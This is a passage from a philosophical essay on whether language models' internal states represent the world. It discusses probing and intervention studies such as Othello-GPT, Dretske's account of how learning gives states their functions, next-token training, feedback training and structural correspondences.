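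This does not show that the translation model uses that information. Suppose two units in the layer both match the language perfectly, but only one connects to later layers. A probe would do equally well with either, since each shares 1 bit with the language. Flipping the disconnected unit would change the probe's guess but leave the translation unchanged.

A powerful probe may also perform computations that the model never does. For example, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them further before it can readily use that information. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, often ones that only add up weighted activations. If such a probe can extract the information, the rest of a complex network presumably could too. But a simple probe may miss information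 that the network can use, so its failure is weaker evidence than its success.

Probes can also pick up a property other than the intended one. Yetman reports that Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time. On negated versions of the statements, their accuracy fell sharply, and some did worse than guessing. Perhaps they had learned something like whether the words in a sentence usually go together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are alike in that respect, although only the first is true.

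To test whether a model uses the information a probe has found, researchers change the activations and observe the output. If activations that carry information about one feature point in a certain direction, adding the right vector can make them point in another feature's direction. The effect should be specific to the feature. If a model uses a pattern that carries information about parts of speech, damaging that pattern should harm the model's grammar rather than its ability to tell dogs from horses.

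Interventions have their own difficulties. A network may have a spare copy of the information, so changing one copy makes no difference. One pattern may also carry information about two properties, so changing it disturbs both. Harding suggests checking whether probes for the second property still work after the intervention on the first.

Even a successful intervention can reveal less than it seems to. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed the model's behaviour in a fair range of cases, but a narrower range than a person's belief about the tower would affect.

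### A board in the activations

The clearest demonstration that Yetman discusses combines a probe with an intervention. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained the kind of network used for language on millions of transcripts of Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on a grid. Each transcript was a list of moves such as "A4, E6, B3", without the rules or a picture of the board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then become the player's.

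The network, Othello-GPT, learned to continue a game with a legal move up to 99.99% of the time. To check whether it had only memorised sequences, the researchers retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. The retrained network chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, including in positions it could not have met in training, which memorisation would not explain.

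Li and colleagues also trained probes to recover the state of each square from the network's activations. Only complicated probes could classify squares as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues instead classified squares as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player about to move. A simple probe was enough for this, because the network encoded the information in a form that depended on whose turn it was.

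Nanda and colleagues then intervened by adding, at each layer, a list of numbers that switched one square from "yours" to "mine", or the reverse, without changing the transcript. Suppose three squares in a row contain my disc, your disc and nothing. I may play in the empty square because this traps your disc. If the middle disc were mine, that row would have nothing to trap. After the interventions, the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

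So the network's activations carried information about the board, and the network used it, though it did not always need to. Late in a game, almost every empty square is a legal move, and Nanda and colleagues found that the network often computed its next move before it had computed the state of the board.

Yetman is neutral about whether such states represent features of text or of the wider world, and Othello is a poor case for deciding. The list of moves determines the position, so any state that tracks one must track the other. A computer could also generate legal transcripts without any board or discs, and a network would learn just as much from them. Suppose that in a real game a player secretly turns over a disc and the scorekeeper misses it. The network's state is now wrong if it is about the discs on the table but right if it is about the position that the recorded moves lead to,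 and nothing in the training favours the first interpretation.

### Did the world recruit these states?

Dretske would ask why training gave a state its influence on the output. For the learning bird, the answer had to include food, because the presence of food determined whether pecking was rewarded.

Next-token training has no such link to the world. The model receives a passage of text, and the next token in the same document determines its error. Once the documents are fixed, nothing else about the world affects the weights.

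Suppose 70% of the documents that complete "The capital of Australia is" use "Canberra" and 30% use "Sydney". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average error of 0.88 bits. If it instead gives Canberra, the correct answer, a probability of 0.99 and Sydney 0.01, its average error rises to 2.00 bits. Training reduces this error, so it pushes the model towards what people write, even though this makes the correct answer less probable.

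Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears the news and people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict the next word. Williams holds that a model's training determines its task, and that next-token training selects for probable continuations whether or not they are true.

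Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that the world shapes what people write. People write "Canberra" because they have been there or have learned about it from others who have. A model trained on their writing is connected to Canberra through them. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from people who were in contact with it.

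This seems enough to show that a model's activations can carry information about the world, at least in the graded sense. The chain would usually fail Dretske's strict standard, because his xerox principle requires every link to be perfect, and writers make mistakes, lie and tell stories. Williams adds that people constantly write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so a word is often a poor guide to whether the thing is present. But a word can carry information about something without indicating that it is nearby. For example, "Canberra" in a sentence about Australia's capital is good evidence about the capital wherever the writer is.

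The comparison with human testimony is less complete, because people who read about uranium have already learned about cups, doors and other people by dealing with them. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's total dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference.

They acknowledge that carrying the information is the easier condition, but argue from efficiency that next-token training can also give states the function of carrying it. There are far more ways of describing situations than there are situations. If there are 200 countries and 50 ways of stating a country's capital, a model could memorise 10,000 sentences, or it could learn 200 capitals and 50 phrasings, which is only 250 items. Training favours the more efficient method, and so favours states that track the situations the sentences describe.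 They make this claim only for limited domains and regard Othello-GPT as the most convincing case.

The argument explains why a model would develop a single state for Australia's capital rather than a separate habit for every phrase. It is less clear that the fact itself lies behind the sentences. People believe Canberra is the capital because it is, and they write it because they believe it, so the belief is closer to the text. If the fact affects the text only through the belief, then by the data-processing inequality the text can't share more information with the fact than with the belief. When belief and fact differ, as in the Kraków case, training moves the model toward the belief.

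Fiction raises the same problem. If many novels agree about the capital of an invented country, a model trained on them will acquire a state for that capital in the same way. One can reply that the causal histories differ before training begins. A full explanation of why writers agree about Canberra has to mention Canberra, while the novels' agreement can be explained by their authors alone. The world is therefore one of the structuring causes of the model's state for Canberra. For the bird, though, food also determined which of its responses succeeded, and next-token training has no equivalent.

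### Feedback and tools

Most chatbots go through further training that may give their internal states the functions they lack. Williams describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which reviewers compare pairs of responses. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings serve as the reward for the language model. If reviewers prefer true answers, truth affects which of the model's habits training preserves. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this the most straightforward way for a language model's states to acquire functions that concern the world.

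On Rupert's reading of Dretske, reinforcement can give a function to a state that already influences behaviour. If that is right, a state produced by next-token training could later acquire the function of indicating a fact, when reviewers begin to reward answers that depend on that state.

But reviewers can reward only what they take to be true. Suppose that half of the possible answers are true and that the reviewers' beliefs are right 90% of the time, whether an answer is true or false. One internal state is on for true answers, and another is on for answers that the reviewers believe. Approval is worth +1 and disapproval −1. The average reward for giving an answer when each state is on depends on how the reviewers decide:

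| State | Reviewers go by memory | Reviewers check a source that is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| On for true answers | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| On for answers that reviewers believe | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The right-hand column assumes that the source's mistakes are independent of the reviewers' mistakes. If the reviewers go by memory, training favours the state that tracks their opinions, even if their instructions tell them to reward accuracy. If they check, it favours the state that tracks the truth. As with the labels that trained AlexNet, the result depends on what people actually do rather than what they intend.

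Coelho Mollo and Millière correctly point out that a model can make mistakes and still have states with the function of tracking facts, and the table is consistent with this. A state that receives a reward of 0.80 because it tracks the truth has been recruited partly for doing so. But another condition, the reviewers' opinion, explains the reward at least as well.

Some rewards depend less on opinion. For example, training might reward a model when a program it has written runs and gives the right output. People choose the test, but their beliefs about the program do not decide whether it passes. The blog post describes robots in which the connection to results is even more direct. Their networks train on images, language, joint positions and records of the robot's actions, and at least some internal states survive because they help the robot bring about a certain result. If a state that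 indicates a cup gains control of a robot's arm because reaching in that direction gets the cup, Dretske's conditions seem to apply much as they do to the rat.

The results matter only if they affect training. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a language model gains no new contents merely by sending commands to a robot's body, or by taking in pixels without the right history of learning. The same should hold for a finished model that looks something up on the web. It receives new information, but its weights stay the same, so what it finds cannot explain why its states have the influence they do.

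There may be an exception, because a model can adapt to examples within a single passage while its weights stay fixed. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research suggesting that the network does something like learning as it processes the examples, and they think this could select patterns of activation that suit a task about the world. If so, some recruitment might happen during a conversation, though it would be short-lived, since a new conversation starts without those activations. They also ask whether, in a system that combines a model with memory and tools, the contents belong to the model, to another part or to the whole system over time.

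Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a version of Swampman, a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. Like Dretske, they hold that the duplicate's states would not be about anything.

### Maps that nobody may be using

Another approach is to study how a model's states relate to one another. There is a *structural correspondence* when internal states can be paired with outside things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. For instance, certain cells in a rat's brain respond to particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to Williams, several models of how mammals plan routes suggest that the brain uses this pattern to find a short route to a goal.

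Language models contain patterns of this sort. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared three models' activations for colour words with a standard arrangement of colours by how similar they look. They found a modest but statistically significant tendency for words for similar colours to produce similar activations. Gurnee and Tegmark found dimensions in other models' activations that followed the order of historical events and the positions of places on the earth.

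Correspondences are easy to find, however. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Williams therefore requires that a system exploit the correspondence. Its processing must be sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match relations outside the system. A model trained on text could always be exploiting a match with patterns of word use rather than with real-world structure. Words for similar colours tend to occur in similar contexts, for example, so the match with colours may be a side effect.

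Patel and Pavlick tried to rule out the possibility that a language model was only remembering particular word pairings. They gave a model sixty examples of colour names with numerical codes for the colours, then asked it to name colours from another part of the range. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when they changed all the codes but kept the relations between them, and 13% when they scrambled the codes. The model had evidently learned something about how the colours were related, but it could have learned this from the way people use colour words.

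There is better evidence that models are sensitive to relations among their own states. Merullo and colleagues studied how models name the capital of a country. In certain layers, adding one particular list of numbers to the activations changed the model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw", from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Often the addition made the right city more probable but did not make it the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. So the relation between a country's activations and its capital's seems to affect the output, though not reliably.

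Chen and colleagues came closer to testing success. They used a probe to find how two models encoded latitude and longitude, then moved the activations for a city away from its true position. The models became significantly worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activations towards the true position helped only slightly.

Williams has two reservations about this result. The models were trained only to predict text, so their success should have been measured by how probable their answers were in text, but the experimenters measured how many were true. They also tested only the correspondence with real places. Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to be closer to the real-world structure, then separately to be closer to patterns of word use, and comparing the effects. This works only if the structure and the patterns differ. They probably do, since "Australia" may well occur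 more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with its capital, Abuja.

A model trained only to predict text might still rely on real capitals. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capital and then adjust the answer. For a model also trained with human feedback, the measure of success would be truth, and the same experiment might give a different result.

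The proposal improves on looking for correspondences alone because it requires finding which correspondence explains what the model does. It also raises the question about recruitment again. What counts as success depends on the training, so a structural theory has the same difficulties about reviewers and writers as a correlational theory.

Landau and Keren raise a similar objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As models get larger, the patterns of similarity within them become more alike, even between text and image models. Huh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models are converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren reply that likeness between two models does not determine what either represents, since it doesn't distinguish correct states from errors. They add that much of the reported likeness disappeared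 when Gröger and colleagues allowed for the growing number of chance correlations in large networks, although some likeness remained at a more local level.

### High mutual information without representation

Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that a system can have high mutual information with something in its surroundings without containing any state that represents it. A language model's activations compress regularities in text, but Wu is asking about states that are directed at something, affect later processing according to what they are about, and can be wrong in a way that the system's own organization registers as a failure. Language models perform very well at many cognitive tasks, but Wu thinks it is unclear whether they have acquired such states.

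The claim about mutual information is correct. Baker and colleagues compare someone who sees normally with someone wearing prism glasses that reverse left and right. Both people's visual systems carry the same amount of information about where things are, but the person wearing the glasses reaches to the wrong side, so the amount of information does not help explain the mistake. But Dretske and Yetman both require more than information for representation, so the argument applies only to people who treat a successful probe as proof of representation.

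Wu also objects to Dretske's appeal to learning. Learning can give a state the function of indicating something only if the system already has the right sort of causal organization, and Wu suspects that this assumes part of what the theory should explain. A possible reply is that the bird in the earlier model needed connections from its states to pecking and a rule that strengthened a connection when pecking was rewarded. We can describe both without saying that any state is about anything. The objection would succeed only if the organization that learning needs already involved sensitivity to content.

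That sensitivity is hard to define. A network's later layers respond to numbers, just as a nerve cell responds to chemicals, and neither responds directly to meaning. Dretske appeals to what a state once indicated. If Wu accepts that appeal for animals, there seems to be no general reason to reject it for networks. If Wu requires more, animals may fail the test too.

Language models meet the requirement that a system register its own failures better in some uses than in others. During training, every wrong prediction changes the weights, but the error concerns the next token. A finished model that states a falsehood usually receives no sign of it unless a person objects. If the model writes a program and runs it, any error message becomes part of its input, and it may correct the program as a result. The model has then received evidence of its failure, but by Dretske's standard it has learned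 nothing lasting because its weights have not changed.
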